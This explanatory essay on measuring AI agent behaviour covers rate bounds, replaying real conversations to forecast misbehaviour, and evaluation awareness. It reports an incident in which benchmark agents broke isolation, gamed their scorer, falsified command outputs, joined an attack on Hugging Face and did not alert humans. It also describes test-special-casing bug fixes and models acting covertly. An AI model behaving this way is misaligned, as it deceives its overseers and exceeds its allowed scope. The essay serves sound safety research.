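To estimate a rate, researchers need a sample that includes runs in which nothing went wrong. Even a sample with no misbehaviour leaves room for some, just as ANYmal's hike without a fall left room for falls. If a behaviour occurs with probability $p$ in each run, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent runs is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

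$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

If a model doesn't misbehave in 300 runs, we can be 95% confident only that its rate of misbehaviour is below about 1%. If people use it a million times a day, it could still misbehave almost 10,000 times a day. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives this approximate upper limit, which would be 0.003% for 100,000 runs without misbehaviour.

This calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the judge catches every case. If the judge misses half of them, the bound doubles to about 2%. False alarms inflate the count. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a behaviour and the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, 100,000 conversations will produce about 10 real cases and 100 false ones.

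Researchers may prefer to concentrate on contexts where misbehaviour is more likely. They then have to correct for the unrepresentative sample. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 20% of runs in a context that makes up 5% of use, and in 1% of runs elsewhere. Its overall rate is

$$0.05 \times 0.20 + 0.95 \times 0.01 = 0.0195,$$

or 1.95%. A sample split equally between the two contexts would show

$$0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.105,$$

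or 10.5%, more than five times too high. Reweighting fixes this by multiplying the rate found in each context by that context's share of real use.

With 1,000 runs, an equal split puts 500 in the risky context instead of about 50, so it measures the rate there much more precisely. It hardly improves the estimate of the overall rate, whose standard error is about 0.43 percentage points compared with 0.44 for a random sample. This is because almost half of the misbehaviour happens in ordinary use, which now gets fewer runs. The correction also requires knowing what share of use the risky context makes up. If it were 10%, the overall rate would be 2.9%.

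### Replaying real conversations

Developers know more than anyone else about how people use their models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses records of ChatGPT conversations to predict how a new model will behave. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, remove identifying information and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then writes the next reply. A model judge labels the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate audit is used to find new ones. After release, the researchers apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

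The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. It leaves out business customers, programmers using the API or Codex, and conversations with attached files, so its results apply mainly to ordinary chat.

For comparison, Williams and colleagues used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which had made earlier models misbehave and so resemble a database of saved cases used as a test. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by at least half between releases, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparisons, while the challenging prompts did so in 7, about what guessing would achieve. The sample is small, but the result fits the arithmetic above, since prompts chosen because they caused misbehaviour don't represent ordinary use.

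The forecasts did less well when compared with a much simpler method, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replay method was more accurate on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and had no overall advantage. Its advantage was clearer among the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially, where it was more accurate on 8. This makes the replay method useful when a developer expects a new model to behave differently, though the developer can't know beforehand which rates will change.

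The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations as well as the older ones. Comparing replays of its own conversations with real use showed the errors caused by the replay software, and comparing the two sets of replays showed the effect of using old conversations. The replay software caused most of the largest errors. Without the errors it caused, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 rather than 21.

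They also report that rates often varied more within a single release than from one release to the next. Some of this variation may come from changes to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. A model's rate of misbehaviour therefore depends partly on the product and its users at the time.

Accurate forecasts don't show that the judge's labels are correct, because the same judge labels both sets of replies and can make the same mistakes in each. Williams and colleagues say that OpenAI had validated the judge's instructions, but the labels may still be imperfect.

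Agents that use tools are harder to replay, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. When a third model had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%. This is encouraging, but two runs can look equally realistic to a model and still differ in a way that affects behaviour.

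Replay also can't find failures that are missing from the sample. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including a case.

### Opening the measurements to others

Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's study because the conversations are private. Other researchers argued in 2026 for a public science of model behaviour, in which independent groups could build, check and improve such measurements. This science would need simulated situations that resemble real use, and model judges with rubrics based on concrete examples and labels that agree with people's. It would also need measurements consistent enough to compare models from different developers and track changes over time.

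The proposal also calls for open data. If researchers publish their transcripts as well as their scores, others can dispute a label or look for a behaviour that nobody had thought to measure. They could also apply a new rubric to old transcripts, which would make it easier to update a measure as new behaviours appear while still comparing new results with old ones. However, published test situations may end up in the training data of later models, which could then recognise them.

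Private conversations with users are the most realistic material, but also the hardest to publish. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat as a substitute. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which participants agreed to release in return for free use of ChatGPT models. They replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with newer models and compared the results with OpenAI's private data. For three GPT-5 releases, the predictions were typically off by less than a factor of three, which is surprisingly accurate given the age of the conversations.

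For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting completed work, the prediction errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and about 3% of the sample was nothing but a greeting. Public data of this kind can therefore help outsiders study chatbots, but researchers studying coding agents need other kinds of data.

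Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four developers. Their ranking of the 11 models it shared with Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, nearly matched Petri's. They suggest that ordinary chats may reveal something about high-stakes behaviour, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary failings such as making things up. Comparing the rankings separately for each kind of misbehaviour would help to decide between these explanations.

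### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, threatens ecological validity because the model may then behave better than it would in real use. OpenAI says evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Williams and colleagues measured signs of it in GPT-5.2.

| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real use | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
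|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, classifies the run as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| The model reasons about how it is being overseen or graded | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |
| The model's reasoning mentions that its alignment is being tested | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests; never in capability tests |

Replayed conversations look much more like real use than traditional tests do. But the top row shows only that a model can identify a test when asked, often from its format, such as an exam-style question. A model solving a maths problem may have no reason to think about who wrote it, and even if it thinks about this, its answer may not change. To find out whether awareness affects behaviour, researchers need to change something, for example by running the same situation with and without the clues that reveal that it is a test.

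In 2025, OpenAI reported that training two models to reason about rules against scheming reduced the rate of covert actions in tests from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. It warned that the models might also have become better at recognising tests. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn, whose group worked with OpenAI on o3, said that some of their alignment training had at least doubled evaluation awareness.

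A doubling of test awareness would probably not explain the whole drop in covert actions. Suppose o3 never acted covertly when it recognised a test, and acted covertly at a constant rate when it didn't. If awareness rose from 20% to 40% of runs, the share of unaware runs would fall from 80% to 60%, and covert actions would fall by only a quarter. A doubling alone would produce a thirtyfold drop only if awareness rose from about 49% to 98%. This is only partly reassuring, because researchers measure awareness mainly from what a model writes in its reasoning, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there.

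### Investigating an event nobody planned

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, began exchanging messages, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents knew they were in a test and spent much of their effort trying to fool its automatic scorer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside investigators learned in six days at OpenAI.

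The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. To estimate how complete the transcripts were, they drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that sent each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages, and a little over 90% of what agents did on the board. This is a good check that others could use whenever they have two overlapping records.

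To infer the agents' motives from their reasoning, the investigators had a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tag the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Each agent could have several motives. The model tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or earlier records for about 30%. METR considers the line between these two motives often ambiguous, and the investigators had no time to check the tags carefully. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, also gives learning about the scorer as the most common reason.

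Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and had worked out an answer that the scorer would have accepted. They kept looking for ways to cheat because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. Much of their later behaviour is hard to understand without knowing about this belief, which was revealed by reading their reasoning and could not have been found from a list of their commands.

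An agent's stated reasons still aren't necessarily the causes of its behaviour. One agent noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, but said it continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Either circumstance might have been enough on its own. It is hard to tell from the transcripts which mattered, because OpenAI selected them by searching for agents that had used the message board or shown signs of taking part in the attack. Tens of thousands of other agents ran around the same time. To learn whether impossible tasks made agents more likely to join in, METR would have needed to know how many agents stayed away among those with possible tasks and those with impossible ones.

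The investigators also looked for agents that considered telling a human what was happening. They found between three and six, none of which did. The 1,300 runs weren't independent, because the agents were reading each other's messages and one early report to a human might have led others to do the same. The absence of reports therefore doesn't put the rate of reporting below about 0.23%, as it would if the runs had been independent.

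METR couldn't verify several things. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained command outputs that agents had deliberately falsified. Those that METR found were small, obvious experiments, but a successful falsification would be harder to notice. A separate log of system calls could help if the agents couldn't alter it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading, also accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR didn't catch it lying but couldn't rule that out.

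OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says every important redaction was mentioned. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it belonged to a wider pattern.

METR couldn't run new experiments on the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it to researchers. Even with complete records, nobody outside OpenAI can now rerun that model from just before it joined the attack and change what it sees. Researchers could stage a harmless version of the message board for GPT-5.6 Sol, but they would have to argue that Sol would join in for the same reasons as the internal model.

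## What the methods assume about agents, measurement and validity

The eight cases rest on different assumptions, so a conclusion that is safe in one may be unsafe in another.

| Case | What researchers recorded | Who set the conditions | Independent agents | Could runs be replayed? | How researchers tested causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers | Every step, including the network's hidden state | Researchers, with a random arena generator | 5 seeds | Probably, in the simulator | Retraining without parts of the agent |
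| Atari agents | Scores and positions of objects | Researchers, who edited the games | 2 in the tunnel test; 10 seeds per algorithm in Toybox's check against the original games | Yes, from any saved frame | Editing the game |
| Agents in causal experiments | Choices and positions | Researchers | Usually 2 per question, with different training | Yes, with branches | Setting one variable at a time |
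| Groups | Game facts, short clips, counts of events | Researchers and the other agents | One population of 30 that copied one another; 3 seeds in hide-and-seek | Probably, in the simulator | A few changes, such as delaying the agents' vision |
| Balloons and walking robots | Sensor readings, routes, falls | Weather, terrain and whoever chose the site | Usually one learned controller per trial, sometimes on several bodies | No | Staging obstacles |
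| Island agents | World states, transcripts, memory files | Researchers | 1 model in the main experiment, with 13 separate memories | Yes as a recording, but a resumed run could go differently | Deleting notes |
| Coding agents at work | Transcripts and, in one study, system calls | Researchers and benchmark designers | A handful of models per study | Restarted, but not repeated exactly | Changing instructions; comparing copies from before and after reinforcement learning |
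| Misbehaviour in real use | Conversations, incident reports, agents' messages | Users and developers | 4 releases in OpenAI's study; mostly 1 model in the attack on Hugging Face | Single replies, yes; the attack, no | Replaying old conversations |

Many of these studies record thousands of episodes, but few include more than a handful of independent agents. How much this matters depends on what counts as an agent and what the claim is about.

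### Where the agent ends

In the ForageWorld study, the agent is a network with a hidden state. Cloos and colleagues use "agent" for the complete system on the island, which includes the model, its harness (the program that keeps prompting it), its body and its files.

Whether the island agents learned anything depends on where the researcher draws the agent's boundary. The experienced and inexperienced groups differed only in their memory files, so the experienced agents learned only if those files count as part of the agent. Otherwise, the model just had better notes to read. Either boundary is reasonable, but a researcher has to use the same one throughout. Counting thirteen agents by their files and then presenting the results as typical of the model would mean switching boundaries.

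Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*, propose a way to find out which part of a system produces a behaviour. They distinguish a foundational layer, which includes the model's architecture and what it can represent, from a modulation layer, which includes its role, its objectives and the rules around it. The researcher changes the prompt, role or objective and observes the behaviour again. It probably comes from the foundational layer if it persists, and from the modulation layer if it changes.

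Agent 12 on the island shows how this rule can fail. Its note about jumping probably kept it from climbing, since the other agents had the same weights and did climb. Under the rule, though, the habit looks foundational, because it survived a large change of objective when the researchers gave the agent explicit goals after thirty hours without a task. The rule works only if the researcher changes whatever causes the behaviour. Notes are easy to overlook here, because Zhang, Zhang and Sun place some kinds of memory in one layer and some in the other.

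A behaviour can also depend on a combination of causes. Suppose model A rewrites failing tests in 20% of runs with one harness and 2% with another, while model B does so in 2% of runs with either. A researcher who started with model A in the first harness and changed only the harness or only the model would attribute the behaviour to whichever they changed. Testing all four combinations would show that the higher rate requires both model A and the first harness.

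### Change during the study

The island agents' memory files kept growing, so an agent had far more notes to draw on in hour 25 than in hour 1, and an average over thirty hours may not describe its behaviour at either time. When Cloos and colleagues compared three Claude models, they allowed for this by using only the first ten hours of the Opus 4.7 runs, because the two weaker models had run for only ten hours. Otherwise Opus would have had three times as long to accumulate playful episodes.

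If the weights are changing too, researchers have to decide what counts as equal experience. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024), a guide to running experiments, gives the example of two agents in a maze. One explores thoroughly and takes 9,999 steps to finish its first episode, while the other finds the goal in 100. In the second episode, the thorough agent may appear to learn faster, although it has had about a hundred times as much experience. Comparing the agents after the same number of steps would avoid this mistake. The same applies to agents with fixed weights and a growing memory.

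Researchers who study a commercial model may not know whether the company has changed the model's system prompt or harness during the study. Repeating some of the earliest runs at the end would reveal large changes.

### Seeds as individuals

Patterson and colleagues compare an agent to a single laboratory rat. In their analogy, an algorithm with all its settings fixed is a subspecies, and the same algorithm with its settings left open is a species. They liken the two sources of variation between seeds to nature (random starting weights) and nurture (different experience). Even in a simple maze, one standard algorithm produced a large gap between its best and worst agents.

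Animal researchers commonly exclude animals that perform badly, because they have identified genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Patterson and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning researchers have no such knowledge to justify dropping random seeds that give poor results. Their procedure for comparing two algorithms requires at least 15 runs of each, and more if the results are still uncertain.

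They also distinguish scientific studies from demonstrations, which show that something is possible. One agent is enough for a demonstration, such as the walking robot's mountain hike, but a claim about what such controllers usually do needs several agents.

In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) measured how much Atari agents vary. They trained agents with three algorithms on five games, using ten seeds for each combination, and had each trained agent play its game 100 times. Their results come from older algorithms and cover only scores, but they show why variation within one agent should be treated separately from variation between agents.

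In some cases, all ten seeds had similarly wide spreads of scores. Someone who watched one game from each seed might conclude that the agents differed in skill, although each was just inconsistent. In Space Invaders, the pooled scores had two peaks because different seeds tended to score differently. In Q\*bert, the scores of each agent trained with the A2C algorithm had two peaks, so the same agent sometimes did well and sometimes badly. The agents' mean score of about 2,425 was among the scores they were least likely to get.

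In Breakout, the scores covered nearly the whole range available on the first level. Clary and colleagues report a mean of 209.3 with a standard error of 3.2, which makes the agents look much more consistent than they were. If that error comes from all 1,000 games, the standard deviation of individual game scores was about 100 points.

This much variation also makes it risky to study only the best agent. Suppose ten agents all have a true average of 200 points and a standard deviation of 100, and each plays 100 games. Each measured average has a standard error of 10, and the highest of the ten will typically be about 215. That agent is no better than the others, and its average would probably fall back towards 200 over another 100 games. Choosing the agent with the highest single score is worse, because it favours erratic agents. The best scorer might also have habits that the others lack,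 which matters in a study of behaviour.

*An Unsupervised Video Game Playstyle Metric via State Discretization* (2021) assumes that agents trained from different seeds play differently. It tested whether software could match a recording to the agent that produced it, using 20 Atari agents from four algorithms with five seeds each. The same test is a useful check for other studies, because if researchers can't use recordings to tell apart two agents trained from different seeds, they have little evidence that the agents behave differently.

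Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, try to reduce the variation itself. They measure how much an algorithm's agents disagree with

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{i,j}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_j(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right].$$

Here $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ are the policies from two training runs, and $s$ is a situation that agents from this algorithm encounter. $D$ is 0 when both policies give every action the same probability and grows as they diverge.

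Their method makes agents choose more randomly wherever estimates of an action's value are unreliable. The probability of an action is proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is its estimated value and the temperature $\alpha$ controls the randomness. Suppose the estimates are 10 for left and 9 for right in one training run, and the reverse in another. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the first agent goes left 88% of the time and the second 12%. With $\alpha = 5$, the figures are 55% and 45%. Estimates from other runs aren't available during training, so the method trains two value networks within each run and lowers the temperature as the difference between their estimates shrinks.

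Across 18 simulated movement tasks, the method reduced disagreement between runs by up to a factor of 100 and the variance in return by about half. Its agents performed competitively but learned somewhat more slowly. An agent trained this way would represent its algorithm better than an ordinary agent does, but the method changes the algorithm, so it can't make an existing agent more representative. Agents that disagree little at each step can also still behave differently over an episode. In 400 steps, the agents that go left 55% and 45% of the time would go left about 220 and 180 times, and could end up in quite different places.

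### Many episodes from few agents

Two episodes from the same trained network tend to resemble each other, so the second provides less new information than an episode from another seed. With $k$ seeds and $m$ episodes from each, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

The within-seed correlation $\rho$ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between seeds. If all seeds have the same average behaviour, $\rho$ is 0 and the effective sample size is the total number of episodes. If each seed always does the same thing but differs from the others, $\rho$ is 1 and the effective sample size is the number of seeds.

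With 5 seeds, 1,000 episodes per seed and a correlation of 0.2, the formula gives 5,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.2), or about 25. So the 5,000 episodes measure the algorithm's average about as precisely as 25 episodes from 25 different seeds. The table uses a correlation of 0.2 throughout.

| Seeds | Episodes per seed | Total episodes | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 18 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 24 |
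| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 25 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 48 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 179 |

As the number of episodes per agent grows, the effective sample size approaches $k/\rho$, which is 25 for 5 seeds. Running each agent for 1,000 episodes instead of 100 therefore adds almost nothing, whereas training five more agents doubles the effective sample size. Researchers still tend to add episodes, because running a trained agent takes much less compute than training a new one.

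Suppose the share of each episode that agents spend near water has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across episodes. Treating all 5,000 episodes as independent gives a standard error of 0.14 points, while using the effective sample size gives 2.0 points. Even the larger figure is somewhat optimistic, because five seeds give a poor estimate of how much seeds vary. A 95% confidence interval based on the five seed averages would extend about 5.6 points in each direction.

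The correlation $\rho$ also depends on the behaviour, so researchers need to estimate it separately for each behaviour they report. For example, agents might all earn about the same reward but each prefer its own route, in which case $\rho$ would be near 0 for their scores and near 1 for their paths.

One seed can be enough when a company wants to know how one particular model will behave, because that model is the whole population of interest. Loon, for example, used the same controller in every balloon it flew with Perciatelli44, and needed to know how that controller would cope with different winds. In these cases the sample has to cover the situations the agent will face. The formula still applies, with tasks or days in place of seeds. A thousand runs on five tasks can give a precise estimate for those tasks but a poor one for others.

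### Choosing which moments to watch

Watching 5,000 episodes is impractical, so some researchers use software to pick out the interesting parts. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, built a system that makes short video summaries of an agent's behaviour. It counts how often the agent encounters each situation and takes each action there, and uses the agent's estimates of future reward. It then selects common and rare situations, decisions where the agent was certain or uncertain, moments of high or low expected reward, and sequences in which the agent gets from a difficult position to a goal.

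To test the summaries, the researchers trained video-game agents with different abilities and weaknesses and asked people online to judge them from the clips. People who saw only good moments or only bad ones formed incorrect expectations. Those who saw a mixture of common and rare situations judged the agent's general ability accurately, and short sequences of the agent overcoming a challenge conveyed its strategy well. Well-chosen clips can therefore help people understand an agent while watching far less of its behaviour.

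When software favours some kinds of clip in a summary, the summary alone can't show how often each behaviour happens. Suppose a robot's recordings contain 10,000 clips, 100 of which show it nearly hitting something. If the software keeps half of the near-collisions and 1% of everything else, the summary will contain 50 near-collisions and 99 other clips. Near-collisions would make up a third of the summary but only 1% of the recordings. Researchers can correct the rate by reweighting the clips if they know how likely the software was to keep each kind. Reweighting doesn't work if the software keeps only the highest-ranked clips, because the others have no chance of appearing.

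Selecting moments by the agent's own reward estimates can also miss its worst mistakes. Some earlier systems show moments where the estimated reward for the agent's best action is much higher than for its worst. If an agent hasn't learned that a ledge is dangerous, its estimates are about the same whether it steps off or not, so the software would skip that moment.

Choosing clips by hand also has problems. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, warn that inspecting a small number of trajectories is unreliable and prone to confirmation bias. The island study introduces its agents with snapshots from a single run of agent 9, whose history was one of the more eventful. Later it shows the lowest- and highest-scoring example of each sign of play, which gives readers a much better idea of what the judge counted. Publishing a random sample of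 clips alongside the highlights would also help.

### Different processes, same outcome

Cherep and colleagues describe two people who each negotiate the same discount for a client. One wins it by listening and finding shared interests, and the other by making threats. Behavioural scientists use the term equifinality for the idea that different processes can lead to the same outcome. The researchers argue that standard evaluations of AI agents do not account for it, and give examples in which two agents earn the same score.

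| Task and measure | One agent | Another agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug; all tests pass | Writes special cases for the tests | Fixes the underlying fault |
| Recommend a product; the customer buys it | Picks whatever has high ratings | Works out what the customer wants |
| Handle a complaint; the customer is satisfied | Refunds the money at once | Asks questions and solves the problem |

To state the problem precisely, let $M$ be the measure of success and $\phi$ the property that matters, such as an agent's strategy. If two policies exist for which

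$$M(\pi_A) = M(\pi_B) \quad \text{but} \quad \phi(\pi_A) \neq \phi(\pi_B),$$

then $M$ does not identify $\phi$. A behavioural test $B$ must give different results whenever $\phi$ differs, even if the scores are the same.

This definition is too weak because a complete recording of an agent's behaviour would usually satisfy it, since agents with different strategies rarely act identically. But agents with the same strategy also produce different recordings, so a difference between recordings doesn't show that the strategies differ. To measure $\phi$, a test must also give similar results when $\phi$ is the same. Researchers could check a proposed test on agents they had trained to use known strategies.

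The researchers suggest, for example, that the size and structure of a code change could reveal whether a bug fix is principled or tailored to the tests. These are reasonable clues, but a good fix and a cheat can both be one line long. Running the code on new inputs affected by the same bug would be a more direct test.

Equifinality also occurs outside language models. Cherep and colleagues cite work showing that controllers that can only switch a motor fully on or fully off earn as much reward as conventional ones on standard simulated tasks, although the abrupt switching could damage a real robot. In another study they cite, a simple rhythm generator that used no sensor input was competitive with learned walking controllers, and it kept working when sensor noise badly degraded the learned ones.

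In a foraging experiment, *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) compared two trained agents with a hand-written program that casts 45 rays ahead to detect good objects, then moves towards them. Over 100 episodes, the scores of the program and of Dreamer-v3, an agent that learned from pixels, did not differ significantly. The researchers take the scores as evidence that the agents forage efficiently, which seems fair. But the scores can't show whether Dreamer-v3 also just moves towards food or does something more complicated. They also don't prove that the program and Dreamer-v3 perform equally well, since a longer experiment might have found a small difference.

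Recordings, like scores, can fail to show differences between agents. The maze agents with and without memory behaved differently only when researchers pushed them off course.

### Crediting agents with too much or too little

When several processes could explain a behaviour, observers tend to choose the one most like their own thinking. In the late nineteenth century, George Romanes studied animal minds by imagining what he would do in an animal's place. Morgan's rule was a response to this. As Cherep and colleagues summarise it, the rule is not to attribute a behaviour to a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it.

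Under the rule, researchers would write that a trained agent "goes to the nearest patch with cows" rather than "plans a route", and that it "posts a full stop when prompted" rather than "rests". The rule is useful because it leads researchers to look for simpler explanations and test them. But it only determines which explanation to prefer until there is better evidence. Even if a simple process could produce the behaviour, the agent could be using a more complex one.

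"Lower" is also hard to define for software. Memorising the timetable of every enemy in Amidar may require storing far more information than avoiding enemies does, although it seems lower because it involves no understanding of danger. Similarly, a language model could need considerable ability to adapt a remembered story to an unfamiliar island, even though "it is imitating something it read" sounds like the modest explanation. In such cases, asking which explanation predicts what the agent will do next is more productive than asking which is lower.

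The opposite mistake is to conclude that an agent lacks an ability because it failed a test. Cherep and colleagues cite the primatologist Frans de Waal, who warned against treating a lack of evidence for an ability as proof that it is absent, and argued that results often differ because the methods differ. An animal may fail because it can't see the object or handle the apparatus. Similarly, the Breakout agents that failed to finish tunnels may just have had trouble aiming.

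Failing a test is stronger evidence that an agent lacks an ability when agents with that ability usually pass. Suppose a researcher thinks an agent is equally likely to have or lack the ability, and an agent without it passes 5% of the time. If capable agents pass only 60% of the time because the controls are awkward, a failure lowers the probability that the agent has the ability from 50% to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95), or 30%. If capable agents pass 95% of the time, a failure lowers it to 5%. Researchers can get closer to the second situation by first giving the agent an easier task that has the same controls and layout but doesn't require the ability. An agent that passes the easy version and fails the hard one is much more likely to lack the ability.

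Comparisons between people and agents need the same care. In *Exploring Exploration*, Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020) proposed putting children and trained agents in the same simulated mazes with the same four actions, which removes some differences in method. In preliminary results, children who explored most of a maze when free to wander later took an average of 66 steps to find a sweet in it, compared with 95 for those who had explored least. The researchers suggest that the children who explored more had built a more complete mental model of the maze. Some children may also have been better with the controller, which would have helped them both explore and find the sweet.

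The same maze is a different test for a child and an agent, because the child arrives with years of experience and can follow spoken instructions, while the agent may need millions of steps of training. The researchers expected most trained agents to search less systematically than the children did, but their preliminary results included no trained agents.

### What people infer from watching agents learn

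Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, studied how observers interpret the behaviour of learning agents. They first interviewed nine people, five of whom had some background in reinforcement learning. Each watched videos of a simple agent learning to cross a frozen lake without falling through holes, and talked about what they saw.

The researchers sorted their statements into four main themes: the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned. One person said the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible". Its reward didn't include safety, but an agent that falls through the ice can't reach the exit, so apparent caution can develop anyway.

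The method probably encouraged people to describe the agent as a person. The agent appeared on screen as an elf, and the interviewer asked what was going on in its "brain". For a larger study with 34 people, the researchers turned it into a cleaning robot that had to avoid breaking vases, and added a robot arm that pushed a box of medicine across a table. People watched clips from early, middle and late in each robot's training and answered questions about all four themes. Their 816 answers contained 1,105 separate statements.

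Observers could tell how well the robots were learning. They noticed that the cleaning robot improved faster at first and the arm improved faster later, which matched the rewards the robots earned. Their explanations of how the robots worked were less reliable. Some said the arm wanted to place the medicine safely for the patient, but its reward depended on the distance to the target and on getting the box there. Another said the cleaning robot had divided the room into four quadrants, although its learning method just stores a value for each action in each position. People explicitly mentioned machine learning or reinforcement learning in only eight cases.

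Hilpert and colleagues consider their four themes a coherent framework that people use to understand learning robots. The larger study is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because its questions introduced the themes. When asked what goals a robot has, people will usually name one, though a few participants said it had none. Participants also read about the robot's purpose before watching, so the patient they mentioned came from the instructions. Showing the same clip with two different introductions would reveal how much of each answer came from the behaviour. One researcher did the main coding, and the study didn't measure agreement between independent coders.

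Some of the human-sounding descriptions were accurate. "It learns through trial and error" is true of both robots, and "he memorized it" is a fair account of a table of stored values. The risk for researchers is that a guess about why an agent does something can sound as natural as a description of what it does.

### Benchmarks and interpretability

Defenders of benchmarks can argue that a fixed score avoids much of this trouble, because nobody has to interpret a video. Cherep and colleagues accept that benchmarks have driven much of the progress in machine learning and don't want to replace them, but they argue that a score is enough only when it identifies the property of interest.

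One answer is to add more scores, for example for safety and efficiency as well as success. Cherep and colleagues reply that agents can tie on all of these and still use different strategies, and that someone has to discover a property before anyone can score it. The second point is more convincing, since better scores could distinguish many of the tied agents. It also suggests that the two approaches are stages of the same work, in which researchers observe agents to find habits that no score covers, then add those habits to a benchmark once they can measure them reliably.

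Cherep and colleagues would also let developers use such measures in training and then test the new agent's behaviour. But an agent rewarded for passing a behavioural test may learn to pass it without changing the underlying habit. Cherep and colleagues propose retesting on data not used in training, which would catch some of these cases.

An agent's method matters when conditions change, because it determines what the agent does next. The Pong agents, for example, did worse when their opponent's paddle stopped moving. The more basic objection that only outcomes matter may therefore hold only while conditions stay the same. Benchmark results can also change with the conditions. Cherep and colleagues cite a study in which the same algorithms ranked differently on two supposedly equivalent versions of a task.

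The case for interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, starts from the fact that researchers who watch an agent see only the situations that arise, however long they watch. Suppose an agent behaves well unless a particular ten-digit number appears in its input. A million tests with random ten-digit numbers would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it. Someone who could read the network might find the mechanism without triggering it.

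Cherep and colleagues see interpretability as a complement to behavioural testing. They grant that it can support strong claims about causes inside a network, but argue that these claims are hard to turn into descriptions of behaviour that hold across settings. Behavioural tests could find a pattern, and interpretability could then explain how the network produces it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues similarly argue from neuroscience that neural activity is often not enough to explain what a brain computes. They add that common methods for comparing activity between networks can give inconsistent results.

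Researchers also need behavioural evidence to confirm what they find inside a network. In the Sokoban study, for example, they checked that the agent's internal plans influenced its moves.
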